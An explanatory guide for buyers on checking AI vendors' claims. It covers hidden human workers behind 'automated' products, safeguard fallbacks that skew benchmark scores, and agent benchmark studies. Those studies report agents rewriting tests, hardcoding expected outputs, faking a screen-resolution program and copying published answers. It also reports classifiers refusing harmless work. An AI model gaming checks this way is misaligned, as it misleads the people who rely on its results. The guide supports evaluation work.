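Federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud on the day the SEC sued. Their announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), puts the app's real automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly completed purchases by hand, while Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly through his claims about AI. Most of Nate's employees allegedly didn't know. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access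 to a dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told staff that the data was a trade secret.

The first public report, The Information's *‘AI’ Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors* (2022), came three years before the charges. Two people with direct knowledge of Nate said that workers in the Philippines had entered the data for "a significant portion" of its 2021 transactions. That is milder than "effectively zero" automation, but the two accounts may be consistent, because the SEC says that Nate began using simple bots in the autumn of 2021 and that they then completed a significant portion of orders without manual work.

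After the article appeared, Saniger said that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases", according to *The First Real Test*, a review of such prosecutions by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In mid-2026 Quinn Emanuel described the criminal and civil cases as still at an early stage, with a status conference in the criminal case due on 5 November. No court had yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

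### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the system eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and software turned the confirmation into speech for the customer. Workers entered 100% of orders in this version and about 70% in a more advanced version that Presto began piloting in June 2023.

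Presto had reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. In January 2023 an executive complained internally that Presto was quoting investors a figure above 95% when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". That August Presto still said its system took more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention", as Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* recalled. Presto began to disclose the off-site workers in October, after learning that the SEC was investigating.

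In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but did not fine it, citing the company's finances and its corrections, among other factors. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Investors had bought the business a month earlier, and it continued to sell the voice system under the name Presto Phoenix (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*).

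### Tesla's robots

At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, guests mingled with the company's Optimus humanoid robots. Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that employees had remotely controlled some of the robots' capabilities and overseen many of their interactions with guests. The robots could walk without outside control. A vendor that claims a robot is autonomous therefore has to address walking, handling objects and conversation separately.

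Some guests found out by listening or asking. TechSpot described a video in which the voice coming from a robot said a human was assisting it. It also reported that many guests did not feel misled. Asking is easy, but it works only if the operator is free to answer honestly.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a robot shown practising martial arts in October 2025 was "AI, not tele-operated", according to Fortune (2025). A video can't confirm this. In person, a tester could ask the company to switch off the robot's network connection and then give it a new task. If the robot carries on, a remote operator is unlikely, unless it has a second, hidden radio link. If it stops, it may still be autonomous, because its AI model may run on a distant computer.

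### Tests a customer can run

A tester can check for human involvement by sending an agent the same small task every hour for two weeks (336 runs) and comparing how long the runs take at different hours. Delays that coincide with shift changes, or with public holidays in a country where the vendor has contractors, suggest that people are involved. According to The Information, orders placed through the shopping app Nate sometimes went through hours after the customer tapped "buy". The tester should take the finishing time from the shop's own order confirmation, because an app can display "done" before the order goes through.

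A second call centre can hide these patterns. When a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of purchases, Saniger had an employee set up a backup centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). Nate's alleged VIP list would also have hidden delays from known investors, so test orders should come from accounts that the vendor can't link to the tester. Overloaded servers can also cause delays in genuine software. Timing is even less useful for a live service such as Presto's, where the worker entered the order while the customer waited.

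Sending many requests at once puts more strain on a hidden workforce. If m workers are free and each needs t minutes per task, n simultaneous tasks take about t × n/m minutes when n is a multiple of m. Ten workers who need three minutes per order would finish 60 orders in 18 minutes, in batches of ten. Software that can run 60 copies at once finishes them all in roughly the time it needs for one. But a call centre with 60 idle workers would also finish in three minutes, and Nate allegedly had hundreds of contractors. Software can also produce batches if the vendor limits how many copies run at once, so the tester should ask about the limit first. It is best to agree on the test in advance without naming the hour, so that the vendor can't bring in extra staff for it.

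If the agent fills in forms, the tester can build a web form and record how the answers arrive. People type at an uneven pace and correct mistakes, while software often fills a whole field at once. The page can also record the visitor's internet address and the browser's language and time zone. Completing a 40-field form in three seconds is good evidence that nobody typed the answers. Slow, uneven typing is weaker evidence of a person, because some automation software imitates human typing to get past websites that block bots. Workers can also avoid suspicion by pasting in prepared text and connecting through a computer in the vendor's country. The form should include something difficult, such as an address that doesn't fit the fields, because people may step in only when the software gets stuck.

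Even if no person is involved, the product may be a set of scripts rather than an AI agent. According to the SEC, Nate's bots could buy only from websites that someone had trained them on. Nate's pitch to investors had warned that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or permanently changes its design. A tester can therefore check for scripts by trying the product on 20 small shops that the vendor is unlikely to have prepared for. A customer who always orders from the same five suppliers may be happy with scripts if the price reflects that.

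### Records and former staff

Vendors have to keep track of who can see their customers' data. Under EU data-protection law, a vendor that processes personal data for another business needs that business's authorisation before it has a subcontractor handle the data. The buyer can ask for the list of subcontractors and look for call centres and staffing agencies. It can also ask which job roles can open a live task, from which countries, and who opened the buyer's own test tasks. A vendor could get around the list by employing the workers through a subsidiary, or by describing their work as "quality assurance". Job advertisements may better show what the workers do. Nate's contractors, for example, had the title "purchasing assistants".

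The buyer should put the same questions to the vendor's suppliers, because a vendor can repeat a supplier's false claim about automation without knowing that it is false. Until September 2022, every voice system Presto had installed for customers ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives understood that people supported that technology to some extent, but the SEC found that Presto didn't know in detail how much human support it needed.

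Former employees can describe what no outsider sees, but what they know depends on the job they had. A former Nate salesperson could have said in good faith that the app was automated, because Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees. People who worked in operations or at the call centre are more likely to know. A checker can ask what they saw, such as what happened to an order when the software failed and who received the alert. Former staff may hold a grudge or have left before the product improved, so a checker also needs a second source or a document.

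The most direct evidence is a count of human interventions in every task, including interventions by contractors and suppliers' staff. A percentage is a poor substitute. Nate's investor rightly asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC, Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97% if one looked at "the automation piece only" and assumed that the users represented the entire world. The answer didn't include the number of orders or how many of them people had completed.

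A vendor can also falsify the count, but an auditor can compare it with the wage bill. Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 orders a day and a person needs three minutes for each. Doing them all by hand would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 workers on eight-hour shifts. If the vendor reports that people handled only 5% of the orders, three or four workers would have been enough, and the vendor would need to explain a contractor's invoice for 60.

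### Disclosed help and the automation rate

Human help can be a sensible part of the design if the vendor discloses it. A person might approve large payments or take over when a caller is hard to understand. Presto's off-site workers improved accuracy, and a restaurant whose own staff no longer had to take orders may have got what it wanted. A low rate of intervention by restaurant staff was a useful figure for the restaurant, but investors also needed to know about the off-site workers because Presto's labour costs would grow with its sales. Customers also have reason to ask who can see their data and whether the service can cope when the workers are unavailable.

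In Nate's case, prosecutors allege fraud, which involves deliberate deception. The SEC's main finding against Presto was a violation that requires only negligence. An undisclosed workforce makes a vendor's figures unreliable for a buyer whether or not the vendor meant to deceive.

The buyer should ask for the automation rate, calculated as follows:

automation rate = tasks finished with no intervention / all tasks started

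"Finished" means that the result met the criterion agreed in advance, and "no intervention" means that no person helped, regardless of who employs them. Suppose customers start 1,000 tasks. The software passes 200 straight to people, and people help with 240 of the other 800. The agent completes the remaining 560 alone but gets 60 of them wrong. A vendor could advertise 70% automation by dividing 560 by 800, but the automation rate is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

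The same calculation shows how far Presto's figure was from the one a reader would expect. If staff at a pilot restaurant intervened in five of 100 orders and off-site workers entered 70, then between 25 and 30 orders went through without any human help, depending on how many involved both groups. At restaurants with the original version, no orders went through without human help.

A low automation rate may still be acceptable, depending on why people stepped in, and the logs of a long task can show the reasons. Even a high rate can hide the cost of people who watch the agent without intervening. In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues against quoting customers an "automation rate" because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. The buyer should also ask for the minutes of human time per task, including time spent watching and approving.

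## Checking a vendor's benchmark scores

Hidden human workers are less of a concern with benchmark scores, because an outside tester may give a system thousands of tasks in a few days. A score can still mislead a buyer if the vendor tested a different system from the one it sells, if the agent used a loophole or saw the answers beforehand, or if the vendor published only its best results. A buyer can usually look into all four in about half a day, using public documents.

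### Was the system tested the one on sale?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with safeguards. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted.

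*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the safeguards worked. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them as a fallback. Customers who connected their own software through the API, as most testers did, got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry the prompt.

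Testers therefore had to decide which model's answers to count. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company with early access, switched the fallback on and counted every answer towards Fable 5's score. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests, and came first with 64.9. The fallback rate varied by subject. It was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, the company's test of professional work.

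Another tester, Vals AI, published two scores for each test, one with the fallback on and one with refusals counted as failures. Fable 5's score on the overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. A buyer who looked only at the index would have missed this effect of the safeguards. If both GPQA scores come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 supplied the right answer to about 38% of the questions.

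*Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long professional tasks, separated the two models' work. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, which recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, close to GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and well ahead of Opus 4.8 (15.8%). The pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% on all tasks combined, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. These rates are consistent if the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, since 0.85 × 22.8 + 0.15 × 17.6 = 22.0. But the same article puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%, so neither share is safe to quote. The scores are also out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which may use a different set of tasks.

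ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, didn't publish a verified score for Fable 5. It keeps some of its puzzles private and tests only models whose providers agree to retain no data, but Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to hand over the puzzles, so the missing score had nothing to do with how well the model performed.

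At the launch, Anthropic said that without the safeguards, people could use Fable 5's skills in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The higher rates in the tests are compatible with that estimate, because most customers don't use the model to answer science exam questions.

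The Batch's writers argued that the safeguards had made it impossible to measure Fable 5 directly. A score without the classifiers would describe a version the public couldn't use, and a score with them would go out of date whenever Anthropic retuned them. Anthropic soon changed the safeguards when it withdrew Fable 5 for a time and then released it again under the same name with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults from monitoring data, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on professional-services tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

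A mixed score, which includes tasks the safeguards diverted from the named model, is more useful to a buyer than a score for that model alone if the buyer's work triggers the safeguards about as often as the test did. If the safeguards divert a share f of the tasks, and the pass rate is a on tasks the named model does itself and b on diverted tasks, the overall pass rate is (1 − f)a + fb. With the Agents' Last Exam figures, a firm with 60% of its tasks diverted could expect a pass rate of about 19.7% instead of 22.0%.

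The share f varies widely, even within one field. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos-grade hype* reports that Fable 5 refused none of 200 security-related coding tasks. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the safeguards flagged all 200 tasks on ProgramBench, another coding test, and that Fable 5 still ranked first. That ranking is evidence about Opus 4.8. In biology, LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Fable 5.1 refused every long task. Anthropic has narrowed its biology classifier, but acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

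Testers still count fallback answers for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, but they label them. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, for example, labels the system "Max, Default Fallback". Anthropic has also become more open about how safeguards affect scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's September score table was the first to show Fable and Mythos together, and that Anthropic attributed a 5.1-point gap on one test to the safeguards in a footnote. The table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted.

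Results still depend on the configuration. Flagged cybersecurity questions now go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5, but API customers have to set this up themselves. A customer who doesn't will get refusals where the tester got answers. Anthropic also blocks some requests without any fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

Meta's Llama 4 is a simpler case than Fable 5's mixture of two models, because users could not get the tested model at all. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta's announcement mentioned that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which developers could not download. LMArena said afterwards that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to please voters.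 TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version later came 32nd.

In both cases, the buyer compares the exact model identifier and settings used to get the score with those in the contract or price list, and asks whether any other model answered part of the test.

### Did the agent do the task or exploit a loophole?

Even the right system can get a high score through a loophole in the task or its scoring, without doing what the designers wanted to measure. This is called reward hacking. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and sometimes that behaviour is exploiting a loophole.

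NIST, the US standards institute, defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended. It doesn't matter for the measurement whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood that the solution was unwelcome. NIST also notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

Its background paper from late 2025 lists several cases in which other evaluators found models cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, saw models change the tests or the scoring code, or find the reference answer used to check their work. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic rewrote benchmark tasks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

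Agents cheat much less often when the tests are fair. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in a folder where they could read and edit the test files. On 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers into its program 0.7% of the time and Claude Code 2.1%. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, the rates were 44% and 33%. The second sample is small and the models are old, but these results and those from the impossible tasks suggest that agents cheat most when they can't pass honestly. A buyer should therefore be most suspicious of high scores on tests that experts consider faulty.

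Loopholes are common in agent benchmarks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the scoring code, but they managed it on 323 tasks, or 16%. On the widely used Terminal-Bench 2.0, they managed it on 13 of 89 tasks. One task required the agent to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions, and some agents instead replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that always prints the expected three. The models were told to cheat, so these figures don't measure how much of a published score is false.

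An evaluator has to read the logs to find out whether a loophole inflated a score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say the evaluator should establish that the test made a shortcut available, that the agent used it, and that the scoring gave credit for the result. They call the underlying requirement "protocol validity", meaning that the score should be impossible to earn without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

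One of their cases comes from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. The agent had to find a sorting network with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length.

1. The task description mentioned a publicly documented best network with 60 comparisons, so the answer was available outside the test.
2. The agent submitted the published network. Its log contained no search of its own for a solution.
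3. The scoring program checked that the network worked, counted 60 comparisons, and gave full marks.

The agent broke no rule, and the network is correct. A customer who needs a good sorting network would be happy with it. The score is misleading only as evidence that the agent can discover such a network, which the task's name, "discover_sorting", implies. So whether reward hacking undermines a vendor's claim depends partly on how the vendor words the claim.

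Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a score as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They could calculate G in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the scoring program gave full marks to an empty submission.

The audit's most striking result was on Frontier Science, OpenAI's test of scientific research problems. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 passed 494 of 960 runs, but the audit found shortcuts in 331 of those passes (67%). Usually, the agent had looked up the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. Counting only the other 163 passes would cut the pass rate from 51% to 17%. The true rate without shortcuts is probably somewhat higher than 17%, because the agents might have solved some of the problems without copying.

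GPT-5.5, an AI model, judged the runs. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest solutions. The audit found shortcuts about as often on AutoLab, in 24 of 36 runs. The rate was below 22% on every other benchmark. For some of these, the researchers had preselected suspicious runs, so those rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. Several of the researchers work at Tencent, and the audit found almost no shortcuts in Tencent's own internal tests.

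Extra hidden tests are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests for each problem, but three rule-of-thumb solutions from Claude Code still passed all of them. They found that an AI judge worked better when it read the submitted program. Repairing the scoring also helps, but doesn't always eliminate cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had AI agents repeatedly attack and patch the scoring, a stronger model's success rate at cheating fell from 76% to zero on KernelBench, a test of fast graphics-chip programs, but only from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench.

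A buyer can ask the vendor who read the logs of the passing runs and what they found. If the logs are public, the buyer can open some of them at random and look for an agent that reads or edits the test files, searches for the benchmark by name, or writes answers for particular inputs into its program. If two-thirds of the passes are false, reading three logs gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. If 5% are false, a similar chance requires about 60 logs. An implausibly good result is worth checking first. For example, the speed-ups reported for Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer came partly from a loophole.

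### Could the agent have seen the answers?

A developer may have trained its model on web pages that contain a public benchmark's answers, or the agent may find the answers during the test. In an example from NIST's paper, Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

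Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of coding agents. It consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The original repairs are public because the projects are open source. In 2025, users noticed that some agents had searched the project's stored history and found information about later versions of the code.

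OpenAI helped create the 500-bug set in 2024 but stopped using it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the bug description doesn't mention, a good engineer would fail it, but an agent that remembers the original repair would pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming, so a vendor's lead of a few points on SWE-bench Verified deserves little weight. A very low score is still a bad sign, because most agents had the same advantages.

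OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but agents can take shortcuts on newer tests too. Shao and colleagues confirmed shortcuts in 14 of 130 suspicious runs on that benchmark, including one where the agent found the original repair in public records.

The best protection is a test that the developer has never seen. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq observed many models doing significantly worse on ARC's semi-private puzzles than on its public ones. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for mistakes, and the tester has to send the tasks to the vendor's computers, which is why ARC Prize cared so much about data retention.

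A developer can also train for a test without having the answers. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model made a large gain on that test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though the company hasn't explained the gain. But on Witness, a private test with interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Training on similar puzzles may produce real skill, but it may be narrow, and the buyer's tasks are unlikely to resemble the puzzles.

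If a benchmark has both old and new tasks, the buyer can also compare the agent's scores on tasks published before and after its model's training data ends. Suppose the agent passes 80% of the earlier tasks and 55% of the later ones. The later tasks may just be harder, so the buyer can look up the scores of an older model whose training ended before either group was published. If that model drops only from 50% to 45%, harder tasks explain about 5 points of the agent's 25-point drop, and leaked answers become the most likely explanation for much of the rest.

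### Which results did the vendor leave out?

A vendor's published score can be correct and still be the best of many the vendor obtained. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's rules allowed companies to do this and to publish results only for the variants they chose. LMArena disputed parts of the study and argued that testing before release helps developers find the version people like best.

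Publishing only the highest score from several variants inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Chance makes every measurement a little too high or too low, and the highest score is usually one that chance raised. If the scores of k equally good variants follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest is on average about 1.2σ above the true value for k = 5, 1.5σ for k = 10 and 2.0σ for k = 27. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 27 would therefore score about 4 points too high. The vendor can correct this by testing the chosen variant again and publishing the new score.

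The vendor also chooses the model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings in September, and its score rose from 58 at the lowest to 66 at the highest, which used 11 times as much output text. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. A buyer who plans to use a cheaper setting should look for the score at that setting. The choice of scaffold can shift a score as much as the effort setting does, or more.

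Allowing several attempts per task also raises a score. Results labelled "pass@1" count a single attempt, while "pass@5" usually counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Pass@5 is reasonable when a program can pick out the successful attempt, but not when a customer would have to check all five. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times and showed that the difference can be large.

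Vendors and testers sometimes disagree about which settings are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got that result with its latest API and two additional settings that ARC Prize had not used. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. He ruled out scaffolds built specifically for the benchmark. A buyer can apply the same rule to any vendor's score, because a scaffold that only works on the benchmark isn't part of the product.

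A benchmark's version is easy to overlook. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index in September, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page now lists it at 50, apparently because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the current version, 15 points higher than Fable 5.1. Someone who compared this November score with Fable 5.1's September score would think the newer model was slightly worse.

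Whole benchmarks can also be missing. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued had no public scores. If the vendor publishes a table of scores, the buyer can compare it with the vendor's previous one and ask about any test that has disappeared. The vendor may have dropped the test because it was faulty, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, or because the new model did badly. A table is mildly reassuring if it includes tests on which a competitor's model scored higher. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, for example, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scoring 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Fable 5.2 scoring 51.4%.

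### A reading order for a score table

The examples below come from that table, which compares five models on 14 tests, unless they name another source.

1. **Choose the rows.** Pick the one or two tests closest to the work the agent will do and ignore the rest, including any average. If no test is close, stop here and spend the time on a trial.
2. **Check the name in each cell.** The best score for rediscovering known security flaws, 89.6%, belongs to Mythos 5.2, which customers can use only after Anthropic has approved them. Fable 5.2 has no score in that row.
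3. **Read the footnotes.** On CyScenarioBench, another cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%. A footnote explains that each company's scores come from different tasks, so the two can't be compared.
4. **Compare the settings.** On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Fable 5.2 ran at "Xhigh" effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. Look for the scaffold, the number of attempts, the cost per task and the fallback setting as well. Some of these may be only in the longer technical document that accompanies the model.
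5. **Find out who ran the test.** Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the freelance test from the Center for AI Safety, and 17.9% for the version before. Look for the same figures on the benchmark owner's own site.
6. **Search for known faults.** Enter the benchmark's name together with "contamination" and "reward hacking". Note whether the tasks are public and whether they are older than the model.
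7. **Turn the lead into a number of tasks.** On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 38.2% to 34.2%. If both did the 147 public tasks once, the lead is six tasks, which could easily be chance.
8. **Write to the vendor about the gaps.** Ask how many versions and settings it tried, which results it left out, and whether anyone read the logs of the passing runs.

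Steps 1 to 3 take a few minutes and may rule out the comparison the vendor wants to make. Step 6 takes longest, because reports of faults are often in technical papers. If the score still matters to the decision after step 8, the next check is to have someone outside the company reproduce it.

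## Rerunning a published result

Reproducing a result is easiest when the vendor has published the program the agent wrote, because anyone can try it without the vendor's help. Rerunning the agent costs far more and will produce a different program each time, because a model's output varies between runs.

For software, a checker can follow these steps:

1. Fix the exact version. Programmers save each change to a project as a "commit" with its own identifier. Ask the vendor which commit produced its screenshots or figures, and write the identifier down before testing.
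2. Build the program on a clean machine that has only the tools listed in the vendor's instructions. A developer's own computer often has something extra that the program turns out to need.
3. Run the simplest case. For a browser, that is a page with one line of text. For a compiler, it is "Hello World", the short program that beginners write first.
4. Look for borrowed components. Most projects have a file that lists the outside software they use. Code that someone copied into the project may not be on the list, so search for that too.
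5. Read the history. It shows when each part appeared and which account added it.
6. Test the headline number under changed conditions. Change something that shouldn't matter, such as the input data or the order of the tests, and see whether the number stays the same.

If the program fails at step 2 or 3, the checker should send the vendor the full error message before publishing anything, because the cause may be a single missing file.

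### Cursor's web browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, reported that its agents had built a web browser "from scratch" in close to a week. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, described hundreds of agents working on one project and writing more than a million lines of code. The post linked to the code and included a video of the browser displaying pages. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

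Two days later an outside developer, embedding-shapes, tried to build Cursor's browser and got 34 errors. The developer then checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). GitHub's automatic checks on the project were also failing, which anyone could see without building anything. Cursor's post gave no build instructions and named no working version. The developer wanted the browser to at least compile and display a trivial page, but acknowledged that Cursor had never explicitly said it worked.

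Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the system running the agents could leave the code incomplete and had done so when the post went out. Lin had since added a newer version that fixed the build. In an interview with the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said that Cursor deliberately let agents introduce small errors, because they would keep waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. Other commits soon fixed the errors, and Lin said they stayed at a stable rate instead of piling up.

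This explanation is plausible, and it makes the 100 broken commits less damning than they sound. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At 2,000 an hour, 100 consecutive commits cover three minutes of work. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, so a checker would have learned more by testing every 300th, or about 100 in all. If none of that sample had compiled, the checker could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all versions did. But Cursor needed only one working version to support its video, and could have found and named one before publishing.

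*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a blog entry with the same title as Lin's post, reports that the newer version did work. Willison followed the new build instructions on a Mac and got a browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, though its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. Willison's own site was legible but repeated a closing quotation mark that should have appeared once. Willison called the results "very impressive" and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser engine.

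### What "from scratch" meant

Truell had said that the part of the browser that displays pages was "from-scratch in Rust", a programming language, and that the browser had its own engine for running JavaScript, the language behind interactive web pages. A Hacker News user, nindalf, checked the project's list of outside software and found two components from Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started, and one that gives access to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. From this, nindalf concluded that the browser was only calling code written by people.

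But a list of components doesn't show how much the browser relies on each one. Another user who looked into the code told wilsonzlin's critics that the browser used Servo's components for only a few jobs, such as splitting a page's HTML into its basic units. The developer of Taffy, a library that calculates where things go on a page, found that the browser used Taffy for two modern layout methods. The code for older methods looked custom-made, though similar to Servo's.

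Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves, and began removing those parts. But Lin rejected the charge that the agents had only glued components together, saying they had been developing the JavaScript engine, most of the layout code and much else. Lin told Willison that the agents had chosen the components, because the instructions didn't say which ones they could use. One agent had apparently brought in QuickJS as a stopgap because other agents hadn't finished the new JavaScript engine.

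Removing a component and seeing what stops working is often the quickest way to find out what it does. A checker can also test a feature directly. On the forum, nindalf challenged Lin to open Acid3, a page that tests browsers with JavaScript. Another user tried it, and nindalf concluded from the screenshot that no JavaScript was running. In the interview a few days later, Lin confirmed that the agents had switched JavaScript off while they were still building the engine.

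| Claim about the browser | What outsiders found |
|---|---|
| Agents wrote over a million lines of code | Not in dispute, but a poor measure of quality |
| It works (implied by the post and video) | False of the version online on 16 January; true of simple pages by 19 January |
| It is "from scratch" | False as worded, though agents wrote large parts of it |
| It has its own JavaScript engine | The code existed but was switched off |
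| Agents worked for a week without human help | The code can't confirm or refute this |
| Hundreds of agents can make real progress together | Supported by the later version, but a few agents might have done as well |

In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer formerly at Mozilla, found it impressive that the browser somewhat worked and that agents could manage so much code, even poorly. But he said it was "definitely not a good browser engine", a view that fits most of this evidence. Servo and a rival, Ladybird, each did much more with about a million lines of code.

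### One engineer with one agent

The developer who had failed to build Cursor's browser then made another browser. The rules, set out in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), were to take three days, use no third-party Rust components, and support Windows, macOS and Linux. The browser could still use each operating system's built-in libraries, for example to draw text.

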